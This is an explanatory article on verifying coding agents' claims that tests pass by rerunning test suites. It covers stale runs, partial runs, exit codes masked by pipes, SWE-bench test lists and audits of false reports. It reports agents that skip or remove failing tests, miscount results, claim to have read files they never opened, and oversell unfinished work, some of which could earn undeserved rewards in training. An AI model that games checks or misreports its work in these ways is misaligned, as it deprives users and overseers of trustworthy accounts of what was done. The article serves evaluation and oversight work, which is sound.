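# Verifying claimed test results by rerunning test suites

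## What does it mean to check a test claim by running the tests again?

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task finished. It then hands over the changed files with a written report, which often includes a claim such as "all tests pass". Tests are small programs that check whether other programs behave as expected. They are normally stored with the code, so anyone who has the files can check the claim by running the tests again, independently of the agent, and looking at the results. The person or program that does this is the checker.

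Few people follow an agent's work step by step, so they rely heavily on its report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, define a work report as the agent's complete account of its work at a given point in a conversation. They describe developers who hand off a task and come back to that account, and agents that resume a job in a later session with little other information. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length review of how engineers evaluate and run such systems, says that an agent's report can at most make its work ready for checking, and that only independently observed evidence can make the work complete.

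### Tests, runners and exit codes

pytest's *Anatomy of a test*, part of the guide to a popular tool for testing programs in the Python language, divides a test into four steps: arrange what the test needs, act once on the code, assert something about the result, clean up. An example in the documentation of Python's *unittest*, a similar tool, takes the word "foo", converts it to capitals and requires that the result equal "FOO". The line with the requirement is the assertion. If the conversion returned "Foo", the assertion would be false and the test would fail. If the code crashed before reaching the assertion, the tool would count an error instead.

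A project's test suite is the full set of its automated tests. A test runner, such as pytest, is a program that finds the tests, executes them and reports a result for each. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) records a run in which a user asked an agent to check whether the tests now passed. The agent started pytest without naming a file or folder, which makes it run everything, and after 284 seconds pytest reported 1,426 tests passed, 15 skipped and 4 errors. Another command recorded there named a single file and ran 38 tests in under a second. This difference in time gives an agent good reason to run only part of the suite while it works.

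A skipped test is one that the runner finds but has instructions not to run. It counts as neither passed nor failed. There can be good reasons to skip a test. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests* mentions tests that only make sense on Windows and tests that need a database that is unavailable. But skipped tests don't make the overall run fail. In one example in the Python documentation, all four tests are skipped and the summary reads "OK (skipped=4)".

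Programs that start a test run rarely read the summary and instead check the exit code, a number that every command returns when it ends. Zero conventionally means success and anything else means failure. According to GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash command line, this convention leaves one well-defined way to signal success and many ways to signal different kinds of failure. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven codes, including 0 when all tests passed, 1 when some failed, and 5 when pytest found no tests.

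Software teams were rerunning tests long before coding agents existed. Continuous integration is a service that runs the test suite on every change. Without it, programmers must remember to run the tests each time they change something, as the Carpentries Incubator's beginner lesson *Continuous Integration for automated testing* explains. GitHub's version can build and test every pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting approval. Such a service is already a checker in the sense used here, but it normally runs the test files as the change left them, so any test the agent disabled stays disabled.

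Companies that train agents need this check for another reason. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at many tasks, a scoring program gives each complete attempt (a rollout) a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. If the scoring program relies on the agent's report, a false "all tests pass" gets the same reward as a true one and takes less work. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits stated success rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on its feedback may reinforce false reporting. As a precedent they cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated a computer's responses learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the simulation more accurate. Rerunning the tests produces a score that doesn't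 depend on how the agent words its report, though the agent can still affect it by editing the test files.

### Three statements in one sentence

"All tests pass" can mean that the agent ran tests at some point and they passed, or that the tests pass on the exact files the agent hands over. Many readers take it as the stronger claim that the code is correct.

If an agent edits a file after its last test run, that run becomes a stale run. It happened, but it no longer describes the final version. Yang and colleagues document the same mistake with a health check. An agent submitted a fix for a live service and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it identified an older version of the code. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

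A rerun shows whether the tests pass now, but not whether the agent ran them earlier or what results it got. An agent that never ran a test may write "all tests pass" and happen to be right, so the rerun passes even though the agent's account of its work is false. The evidence for what the agent did is in the record of the commands it ran and the output it received. Yang and colleagues used such records, comparing each claim with the logged actions, and they note that nobody can restore the original task environments from the transcripts. Someone deciding whether to accept the files mostly needs to know whether the tests pass now, while someone training an agent to report honestly also needs to know what the agent did.

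Code can pass its tests again on a rerun and still be incorrect. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes an attempted repair to Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold text back briefly before they print it, and a "flush" command forces it out. The task was to fix a part of Django where this command had no effect. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether any flush reached the underlying output. An agent built on a Qwen model changed the code so that every write caused a flush, but the explicit command still had no effect. The official test passed. The change also caused a crash with outputs that accept text but have no flush command, although these had worked before.

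*FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend programs in stages and are scored on hidden tests, which they can't see and which are used only for scoring. The agent's own last tests passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing the agent's own tests barely predicted passing the hidden ones. The agents had chosen their own tests, and an established project suite may well be more demanding. Even so, a perfect rerun of the agents' tests would have confirmed their results without revealing the failures on the hidden tests.

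### The procedure in outline

The checker first decides which tests and which version of the code the claim covers, since "all" may refer to the whole suite or only to the part the agent was working on. It is best to decide this before seeing any results, because a checker who already knows the outcome can choose a reading of the claim that fits it.

Next the checker freezes the files by making a copy of the final version that no one, including the agent, can alter. It also records a digest of the copy, a short fingerprint computed from the contents that changes when the contents change. Under Gao's definition of success, a repair counts as supported only if the latest result for each of two named checks is a pass tied to the digest of the final source, and both checks pass again after the agent has stopped.

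Then the checker runs the tests on the frozen copy, records the exit code and the result of every test, and compares them with the claim. Comparing them with results from the same tests on the starting version, the code and tests as they stood before the agent began, is more informative because it separates old failures from new ones. It also helps keep the checker from blaming the agent for the checker's own mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports such a mistake, discovered after the experiment. The software had called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the reference implementation. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had been counted as invalid.

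The check ends in a verdict of confirmed, refuted or undetermined. Without the third option, a checker whose test run never started would have to guess. The checking model in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) is instructed to answer "unverified", with the reason, if the decisive check cannot run because a tool or a password is missing or the program does not build. It must never assume that the code works. Jarmak ties each verdict to the version of the files, the version of the checking program and the environment of the run. If any of these changes, the old verdict is only a record of a past run.

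### An example project

A hypothetical project has 1,200 tests. Ninety of them are in the folder for the parser, the part of the program that turns text into structured data. On the starting version, 1,180 tests pass, 8 fail and 12 are skipped. Two of the failures, test A and test B, are in the parser folder and come from the bug the agent is supposed to fix. The other six need a database server that is not running.

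The agent changes the parser, and test A passes. Test B still fails, and the agent marks it as skipped. It runs the tests in the parser folder and gets 89 passed, 1 skipped, with exit code zero. It then edits one more source file, which breaks test N, a test in the same folder that had been passing. The agent reports "All tests pass" without running anything again.

The checker runs the whole suite on the final version. It then restores the original test files, which removes the skip mark from test B, and runs the whole suite again.

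| Run | Passed | Failed | Skipped | Test A | Test B | Test N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version, whole suite | 1,180 | 8 | 12 | fails | fails | passes |
| Agent's own run, parser folder, before the last edit | 89 | 0 | 1 | passes | skipped | passes |
| Final version, whole suite | 1,180 | 7 | 13 | passes | skipped | fails |
| Final version with original test files, whole suite | 1,180 | 8 | 12 | passes | fails | fails |

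The claim is refuted whether "all tests" means the whole suite or only the parser folder. The whole suite has seven failures. On the final version, the parser folder has 88 passes, one skip and one failure, which is test N. The report is partly right as an account of the agent's own run, since the agent did run 90 tests, one of them marked to be skipped, and none failed. The six database failures existed before the agent started. If they had been the only failures, the verdict would have depended on whether a reader takes "all" to include tests that could not have passed on that machine. Test B shows that the code is not correct, since the bug it was written to catch is still partly there.

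The totals show almost none of this. All three runs of the whole suite have 1,180 passes and end with exit code 1. The agent repaired test A but caused a regression in test N, which passed on the starting version and fails on the final one. These two changes cancel out, so the last row has the same three totals as the first, and a checker who compared only those would conclude that the agent had fixed nothing and broken nothing. To find the changes, the checker has to compare the two runs test by test, by name. With the original test files in place, 1,198 of the 1,200 results are the same as before, and the two that differ are A and N.

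## How often are reports of passing tests wrong, and in what ways?

The agent in the example project did run tests, but its report was wrong because it had run only 90 of the 1,200 tests and then edited another file. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Tests bestanden?*, a German article for software developers, that no representative rate exists for such mistakes among users of coding agents. The most direct evidence comes from two small audits in which developers checked the test claims in their own sessions. In each, about a third of the claims that they could confirm or refute were wrong, mainly because of stale runs.

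### Five kinds of false report

In the simplest case, the agent never runs the tests. For instance, it changes the parser in the example project and writes "all tests pass", but its log contains no test command.

A stale run is harder to spot because the log does contain a successful run. A reader can identify it by checking whether the last test command comes before the last edit, as it does in the example project.

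An agent can also run part of the suite and report on the whole. The command `pytest -k parser` runs only the tests whose names match "parser". The report is false if it says "all tests pass" instead of "the parser tests pass". Cornelißen advises readers to check the number of tests and the running time. A suite of 3,000 tests that finishes in two seconds is suspicious.

The exit code of the test command can also be lost when its output goes through a second command. Agents often do this to keep only the end of the output, which may run to thousands of lines. In `npm test 2>&1 | tail -20`, the vertical bar (a "pipe") sends the test output to `tail`, which prints the last 20 lines. The command line then returns the exit code of `tail`, which is zero even if tests failed, because printing 20 lines rarely goes wrong. A setting called `pipefail` prevents this by making the whole line fail when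 any part of it fails. If the agent in the example project had run the full suite on the final version this way without `pipefail`, the last 20 lines would probably still have included pytest's summary with its seven failures. An agent that read them could have reported the result correctly, but a script that checked only the exit code would have recorded a success.

Finally, an agent can see a failure and still report a pass. Cornelißen cites a user's complaint that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, announced "4966/4966 ALL PASSED" when 4,985 of 4,992 values had passed. The agent had lowered the total, leaving the seven failures out of the count. This is one user's account, and Anthropic closed the complaint as "not planned".

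Yang and colleagues describe a milder case. An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and kept only the output lines that contained "Checked". The remaining output was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside error messages, so the line proved only that a check had run.

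### Two audits of test claims

A software team published the larger audit in October 2026 in Claude Code's public issue tracker on GitHub. According to Cornelißen, the team collected 357 statements that tests pass from 150 of its own sessions. It checked each statement against the session log, which records commands, exit codes, file changes and times. The team found a matching run for 178 statements and none for 80. Another 5 contradicted the log, and the team could not decide 92. These add up to 355, and Cornelißen does not account for the other two. The team looked more closely at 36 of the unsupported statements and found that 32 relied on stale runs.

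Of the 263 decided claims, 85 (32%) were unsupported or contradicted. Another 92 claims were undecided. Counting these, the unsupported or contradicted share would be 24% if all 92 were sound and 50% if none were. With or without the undecided claims, outright contradictions make up a little over 1%.

Vinzenz Eiberger, a developer, published the other audit in September 2026. It covers two weeks of his own work with Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By Cornelißen's account, 35 of 101 claims were untrue when the agent made them, and 34 of those were stale.

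AI agents made these classifications under Eiberger's direction, and models make mistakes at this kind of work. To measure the errors on a related task, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a set of work reports with the matching logs and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It flagged 60% of the claims that the researchers themselves had marked as unfaithful, and 21% of its alarms were false. A version that worked from a detailed guide to the ways reports go wrong flagged 87%, with 9% false alarms. Eiberger's labels may well be more accurate than these figures suggest, because his question was narrower and comparing the time of the last test with the time of the last edit takes little judgement.

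An audit of logs does not show how many claims a rerun would refute. If the last edit in the example project had not broken test N, an auditor would still call the agent's run stale, but a rerun of the parser folder would find no failures. Conversely, a claim that the log supports may fail on the checker's machine, for instance because it has no database server. The figure of about a third therefore measures how often these agents lacked up-to-date evidence for their claims. The share of reports made while a test was actually failing is probably smaller, and neither audit measures it.

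The team also found that 1,514 of its 2,084 test runs, or 73%, piped their output through `tail` or `head` (which keeps only the first lines). An agent can often read the result from the lines that remain, so these are not false reports. But unless `pipefail` was on, the exit codes of most of the team's test runs were useless as evidence. That may also help explain why the team could not decide so many claims.

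Both audits have a selection problem. Developers who already suspect their agent's reports are unreliable have more reason to check them, and developers are more likely to post striking results. The team warns that its numbers describe only its own sessions and are not an estimate for anyone else's. Eiberger doesn't want readers to use his figures to compare Claude Code with Codex.

### Larger samples that count something else

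*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger search by the research organisation Transluce. It covered 8,600 real sessions, some from Transluce's own work and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers agreed to share. A language model judged each session for "overselling", or giving the user a better picture of the work than the log supports. According to Cornelißen, the model found overselling in 34.7% of the public sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own.

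Transluce's 34.7% matches Eiberger's 35 out of 101 only by coincidence. Transluce counted sessions, while Eiberger counted claims about tests. Transluce counts a session as oversold if the agent calls an unfinished task done, invents data or says that a web page works when it could not open the page, none of which has to involve a test. A session with five false test claims counts once, and a session with no test claims still enters the total. The rate of false test claims in Transluce's sessions could therefore be higher or lower than 34.7%, and it can't be calculated from the published percentages.

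The same method gave a rate of 34.7% for one group of sessions and 5.7% for the other. The users, tasks and models all differed, so the cause is unclear, but a gap this large is a good reason not to apply one team's figure to another.

Yang and colleagues had people label 435 work reports from SWE-chat, one per session, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Transluce's 34.7% comes from the same collection of logs, so the two figures share its biases and don't independently confirm each other. Developers had to opt in, their projects were public, and sessions whose results they abandoned may never have reached the collection. The 37% also covers claims of every kind, from miscounted files to wrong explanations of a bug.

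In a separate part of the study, Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check. Another 12 (3.5%) attributed real work or results to the wrong version of the code or product, the category closest to a stale run. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved.

Stale runs dominate the two audits but are rare among these 339 claims, partly because most of the claims are not about tests. Another reason is probably that the cases came from user complaints. Users have nothing to complain about when a run is stale but the tests would still have passed. If the last edit did break something, the user sees a broken feature and disputes the claim that it works, rather than the test report. Counting complaints will therefore miss most stale runs, and finding them requires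 comparing the log with the report.

### Final code that never ran

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose the tasks and keep complete records. *AgentSWE* (2026) has coding agents build other agents and compares their final reports with the records of their work. It counts a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. Six reports on building an agent from scratch were unsupported by this strict standard. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it handed over differed from every version it had run. The user audits found the same pattern, but in this benchmark no user chose which sessions to examine.

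In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave six models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method that predicts how a structure deforms by dividing it into many small pieces. Each model attempted each task five times with each of two sets of tools, for a total of 1,020 attempts. The researchers could evaluate the programs submitted in 926 attempts, and 249 of those programs, about 27%, were wrong. They then looked at how the agents had checked their work before submitting it.

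The most common faults were tests that covered too little (73.1% of the 249 cases) and reliance on generic consistency checks (70.3%), which a wrong program can also pass. In 28.5% of cases, the tests contained the same error as the program. Two less common faults come closer to a false test report. In one, the agent changed the code after its last test. In the other, it adjusted the tests, or its reading of them, to fit a suspicious result.

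This doesn't contradict the audits, because they started with claims about tests and asked whether a run supported them, whereas Hamdi and colleagues started with wrong programs and asked why the agents' own checks had missed the error. Their tasks also made stale runs less likely. Each task was to write a single function, which an agent can retest quickly, and one of the two sets of tools accepted a submission only if the agent's most recent run had ended with exit code zero. That rule stops an agent from submitting straight after a failed run, but as described, it doesn't require the submitted code to be the code that ran, so an agent could still submit an untested late edit.

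The percentages are less exact than they look, because the three models that independently labelled each of the 249 cases gave identical sets of labels in only 104. A fourth model decided the rest. Every case in the sample is a failure, so the study doesn't measure the rate of false reports among submissions in general.

### A false record inside the agent's own memory

An agent may also accurately report what its records say when the records are wrong. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, tools such as Claude Code replace the earlier part with a summary. A later session may have only that summary to rely on.

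*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a case from July 2026 in which Claude Code ran a script that was supposed to send a series of requests to an online service and save the answers in a file. The first two requests succeeded and their results appeared on the screen, but a time limit killed the script before it saved anything. The exit code was 143, which means the process had received a signal to stop. Claude Code's summary still listed both requests as completed, with their results.

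A new session, running on a different model, received the summary and treated the results as established. The user did the same, as did a separate chat assistant the user had told about them. When the user finally opened the results file, it contained eleven failed requests, presumably from another run, and no successful ones.

The same thing could easily happen with a test suite, although none was involved in this case. Suppose a time limit stops the example project's suite after 600 of its 1,200 tests, and the screen shows 600 passes and no failures. If the summary keeps the passes but drops the exit code, the next session could reasonably report that the tests pass. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* recommends storing each command's exit code with its output and marking the results as unconfirmed if the code is non-zero.

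This is one incident on one user's computer. The paper lists three other episodes from the same two days in which the agent treated something in its working text as fact without checking it, but only this incident involved a killed process. Anthropic has not published enough about how the summaries work to show whether the omission is typical.

### Carelessness or deception?

Most of the evidence on test claims fits carelessness better than deception. An agent with a stale run tested its work and saw the tests pass, but then did not rerun them. An agent that set out to deceive could save time by not running the tests at all. Yet at most 4 of the 36 unsupported claims the team examined closely, and 1 of Eiberger's 35, could have been made without running any tests.

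The errors tend to overstate success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports on creating or improving an agent claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. This pattern could arise without any intention to mislead, because an agent usually keeps working until its tests pass and then stops testing, so an out-of-date result will nearly always be a pass.

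Some cases are harder to excuse because the agent had accurate information and still gave the user a more favorable account. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent asked to update a set of tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick.

Zhang's figures for severe cases put a rough limit on how often Transluce could establish deception. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own. The true rate of deception may be lower, because a case could qualify for either blatant misconduct or serious consequences, so an honest mistake that put faulty code into a live service could count. It may also be higher, because the judge needed strong evidence in the log, and an agent that misleads without writing down its reasons leaves little.

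Agents seem to report their work less accurately when it produces no result as definite as a test run's. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on reviewing collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Many of the agents falsely claimed to have read everything, and runs with such claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that opened every file. These agents reported work they had not done, whereas agents in the test audits had usually done the work, but too early.

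Cornelißen, following Eiberger, recommends a standing instruction in the project's files that tells agents to rerun the tests after the last code change and report the exact command, the exit code and the counts. If agents are merely careless, this should remove many of the stale reports. An agent that knowingly misleads could ignore the instruction, but it would then have to invent a command and numbers, which a checker can compare with the log.

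## Which tests does "all tests pass" refer to?

Readers can tell which tests a report covers if it gives the exact test command and the counts. With only "all tests pass", someone has to establish which tests are meant before a checker can reach a verdict. The phrase has at least five reasonable readings, and in the example project they don't all lead to the same verdict.

### Five readings

On the weakest reading, "all tests pass" means only that the tests the agent ran passed when it ran them. This is true in the example project, although the report omits that the runner skipped one of the 90 tests. The claim can be true in this sense even if no tests ran. For example, Gao describes a helper script for coding agents that starts tests through npm, a tool for JavaScript projects. If npm was missing, the script could still end with "all tests clean".

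Under the second reading, the same tests pass on the final version, which is false because the last edit broke test N. The present tense of "pass" favours this reading, as does the fact that the reader is about to use the final version. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of how coding agents end their work, similarly counts an agent's claim of success as supported only if a run related to the task succeeded on the version the agent delivered.

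The third reading is the literal one, that every test in the suite passes. This is false because seven tests fail: N and the six that need a database server.

Developers often care more about a fourth reading, that no test that passed before fails now. The claim is false on this reading too, but only because of N, since the database tests were already failing.

Finally, the sentence can mean that the tests for this task, A and B, pass. The agent has not met this condition, because the runner skips B. Either this reading or the fourth can be true while the other is false. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave agents 20 requests in a row on the same code, and a later request broke a passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model.

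If the agent had stopped before its last edit, N would still pass, but a run of the whole suite would give 1,181 passes, 6 failures and 13 skipped tests.

| Reading | With the last edit | Without the last edit |
|---|---|---|
| The tests the agent ran passed when it ran them | true, one skip unmentioned | true, one skip unmentioned |
| Those tests pass on the final version | false, N fails | true, one skip unmentioned |
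| The whole suite passes | false, 7 fail | false, 6 fail |
| Nothing that passed before fails now | false, N fails | true |
| The tests for this task pass | not met, B is skipped | not met, B is skipped |

Only two verdicts change. The whole suite still fails because of a database server that nobody asked the agent to start, and the task is still unfinished because one of the bug's two tests has no passing result. A checker who reported only one of these five lines could make the same work look sound or worthless, depending on which line they chose.

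### Where to find the intended scope

The user's request should come first, because the user decides what the work is for. If the request was "Fix the parser and make sure the whole suite still passes", then "all tests pass" refers to the whole suite. Most requests are less specific, and the checker then has to look in the project.

Many projects document their test command in AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions for coding agents. The file can list the commands to run and the conditions a finished change must meet, as Kearns explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (2026). A large project may have several AGENTS.md files in different folders. If two conflict, the one closest to the edited code takes precedence, and an explicit request from the user overrides them all, according to the format's official page, the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md*.

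OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the standing instructions for codex-1, the model behind the first version of its cloud coding agent. These instructions use the same order of precedence and require the agent to run every check listed in an AGENTS.md file that applies to its work. The agent must run the checks after all code changes, even if it has only changed documentation, but a user can tell it to skip the tests.

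A documented command can be narrow on purpose. *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse* (2026), a practitioner's post, recommends separate instructions for each folder, so that an agent that changes the login service, for example, runs only that service's tests. If the parser folder in the example project had its own instructions of this kind, the agent would have been right to run 90 tests as long as it edited only the parser. But OpenAI's rules apply to every file the agent touches, so a last edit outside the folder could have required more tests. The documentation may also specify the environment. The *AGENTS.md* file of systemd, a program that manages services on many Linux systems, tells agents to run their commands through a wrapper that makes more tools available.

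The configuration of the continuous-integration service is another good source. It is less likely than a text file to be out of date, because developers notice quickly when it stops working. If it covers more tests than the documented command, an agent that ran that command and reported the result has told the truth, but the checker should run the wider selection before anyone accepts the change, because the project will run those tests anyway.

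The agent's last test command is useful evidence of which tests the agent meant, but it shouldn't decide which tests the claim covers. Otherwise, the agent would choose the tests used to judge its own work, and could make its report true by running one easy test.

The wording of the report changes only what the agent claims, not what the task requires. "The 90 parser tests pass" can be true even if a test elsewhere fails, but the result may still fall short of what the user asked for.

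When the user's request, the documented command and the continuous-integration configuration conflict, it is sensible to prioritize them in that order. If none of them settles the question, "all" should mean the whole suite. The checker should read the project's files from the version the agent started with, because an agent can edit its instructions as easily as it edits code.

### SWE-bench's two lists

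A benchmark can avoid the ambiguity by listing the tests in advance. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task consists of a bug report or feature request and the code from before the developers addressed it. The developers' solution included changes to test files. The researchers ran the tests in those files twice, first without the rest of the solution and then with it.

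Each test then has two results. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second go on a list called FAIL_TO_PASS, and tests that pass both times go on one called PASS_TO_PASS. An agent solves the task if every test on both lists passes on its version of the code. The median task has one test on the first list and 51 on the second. The first list specifies exactly which tests count as "the tests for this task", and the second specifies which tests to check for "nothing that passed before fails now", although only within the chosen files.

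Assigning these labels requires running the tests, not just reading them. *StatePortal* (2026) points out that each label applies to a test and a particular pair of versions, and is established by running the suite on both versions.

Suppose the developers of the example project had repaired the parser themselves and changed test files throughout the parser folder. Tests A and B would be on the first list, and the folder's other 88 tests would be on the second. The agent's final version passes one test on the first list and 87 on the second, a result Jimenez and colleagues call "Work in Progress". Without the last edit, it would pass one test on the first list and all 88 on the second, which they call "Partially Resolved". Neither result counts as a solution. Skipping B does not help the agent, because SWE-bench treats a listed test as failed if it is missing or has any result other than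 a pass.

Making the lists requires a correct solution to compare with, which someone who has just asked an agent to fix a bug doesn't have. A checker can still run the suite on the starting version and require all 1,180 passing tests to keep passing. The first list is harder to replace. A user may know which failing tests come from the bug, as in the example project, but some bugs make no test fail. *StatePortal* specifically collects repairs where the existing tests pass both with and without the defect. In these cases, there are no "tests for this task" until somebody writes one.

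A test that failed before the repair is also different from one that could not run at all. *SWE-Factory* (2025) calls the second type "error2pass" if it passes after the repair. Such a test may need a function that exists only in the developers' solution, so an agent that solves the problem well but gives the function another name will fail it. *SWE-Factory* advises against using tasks with such tests because they make models look less capable than they are. Jimenez and colleagues removed similar tasks from SWE-bench for the same reason.

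Labels can also become wrong when the set-up changes. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) tried to reproduce 293 Java tasks from two similar benchmarks and found that in some of them the developers' tests passed even on the old code. A checker who is given a list of labelled tests should first run them on the old code.

### Accepted patches that fail the wider suite

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed, so a patch (a set of edits to the code) can break something covered by another test file and still count as correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how often this happens by running all the available test files on 877 patches by three tools. These patches had all passed on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality.

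They looked for tests that passed with the developers' patch and failed with the tool's patch. This excluded old failures, which occur with both patches. They ran each suspicious test 20 more times with the developers' patch to exclude tests with unstable results. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as one that checks for spaces at the end of a line.

Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the wider suite. The three tools' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average, and the highest score fell from 62.2% to 57.0%. In one case, a tool changed how Django encodes visitors' session data. The patch passed the selected tests but failed one in another file, apparently because Django's existing decoding function could not read the new output.

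These patches come from tools current in early 2025, so 7.8% is not an estimate for today's agents. The weakness in how tests are selected doesn't depend on the tool, though, and Gao found examples with other models. Two models made the same change to how pytest looks up warnings. The change passed both checks the models had been given, but it failed the project's unchanged tests because a general search no longer found a more specific warning.

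For benchmarks, Wang and colleagues recommend running all developer tests by default and leaving out tests of coding conventions if only the program's behaviour matters. Someone checking results for a project has less reason to leave these tests out. If the project's continuous integration rejects changes for trailing spaces, for example, a developer needs those tests to pass before merging.

Running every developer test still misses some faulty patches. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write new tests designed to pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the 877 patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide the other 51, mainly because the bug report didn't say what the program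 should do in the disputed situation. Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed every developer test. The other half failed at least one, so running the whole suite is a better default than running a hand-picked part of it.

### Hard cases

A literal reading of "all tests pass" most often goes wrong because some tests were already failing before the task began. Comparing the results with the starting version excludes these failures, and SWE-bench does the equivalent by ignoring tests that fail both before and after the developers' solution. This is fair to the agent, but it can hide new damage. The six database tests in the example project fail whenever the server is off, so they would fail in the same way if the agent had broken the database code. The checker should list them as uninformative, or start the server and run both versions again.

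Sometimes a test that passed before a change should fail after it. If the user asks for prices in euros, a test that expects dollars should break, and an agent that kept it passing would have ignored the request. Such tests also fail with the developers' solution, so SWE-bench can identify them and leaves them out of the score. When there is no known solution, the checker has to decide whether the request implied the new behaviour. An agent can make this easier by naming the failing test in its report and explaining why it fails.

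Old skips are mostly harmless. The runner in the example project already skipped 12 tests, and few people would expect a report to mention them. But a new skip, particularly on a test for the bug itself, removes a result that the reader was counting on. The phrase "nothing that passed before fails now" doesn't rule out new skips, and it would have been literally true if the agent had marked N as skipped. "Everything that passed before still passes" does rule them out.

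Developers can also mark a test as expected to fail, usually to record a known bug. The runner executes it but doesn't count the failure against the run. Old marks are part of the project's normal state, but the checker should treat a new one like a new skip.

Agents often add tests, and the request may well call for them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests. These tests belong to the whole suite, but the checker should count them separately. In the example project, five new passing tests would raise the final version's passes from 1,180 to 1,185 without changing the result of any original test. As in *FeatureArc*, a pass on such tests may also mean little. In the same study, an agent called OpenCode said that its one test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests.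 *Knowing When to Stop* excludes agent-written tests from its check of whether a test run counts as evidence.

Some projects leave slow tests out of the normal command and run them overnight. "All tests pass" can then reasonably mean the normal selection, if the report or the project's documentation identifies the omitted tests. The exception is a change to code that only the slow tests exercise, because the normal run provides almost no evidence about that change. If someone skips tests once just to save time, the claim still covers the skipped tests.

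When a project supports several operating systems or language versions, each combination has its own set of test results. If the example project supported three versions of Python on two operating systems, a complete check would produce 7,200 results, and a full run on the agent's machine would produce 1,200 of them. The checker can confirm the claim for that combination and should call the other five undetermined. SWE-bench avoids the problem by preparing one environment for each release of a project and running everything there.

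### A verdict for each reading, or a more precise report

One remedy is for the checker to give a separate verdict on each reading, as in the table above. This works with any report, however vague, and needs no cooperation from the agent, but it requires a full run on both the starting and the final version. It also produces five verdicts, which may be more than someone deciding whether to accept a change wants to read. The verdicts are most useful when each comes with the question it answers. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) does this for security repairs, using four questions: whether the program still builds, whether the known crash still occurs, whether the older tests still pass, and whether the repair does what the developer intended on inputs close to the bug.

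The other remedy is to require a structured report from the agent that gives the command, the counts and the version of the code. The standing instruction that Cornelißen recommends asks for the first two. For the example project, the agent could report that it ran pytest on the parser folder before its last edit, that 89 tests passed and none failed, and that the runner skipped test B because of a mark the agent had added. Readers would see that this isn't a clean result. The report would also be much quicker to check, because the checker could rerun the command and compare the numbers.

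OpenAI already instructs Codex to support its statements about tests by citing specific lines of terminal output. The *Codex system card* reports that the company trained the agent to provide this evidence so that users can validate its work. In the example, citing the line "89 passed, 1 skipped" would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the agent had edited a file after the test run. The code version therefore has to be a required field.

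An experiment by Gao gives another reason for separate fields. Two models received material about 16 checks and had to state what the results established. All 122 of their verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses got facts wrong and another 11 claimed more than the checks covered. Someone who saw only a single word such as "pass" would have missed all 27 problems.

An accurate structured report can still be inadequate because it covers only what the agent ran. In the example, it would not have shown that N now fails or that the whole suite has seven failures. The two remedies work best together, with the agent stating exactly what it did and the checker judging whether the tests pass within the scope set by the user's request or the project's documentation. The checker also reports any regressions and the state of the task's own tests.

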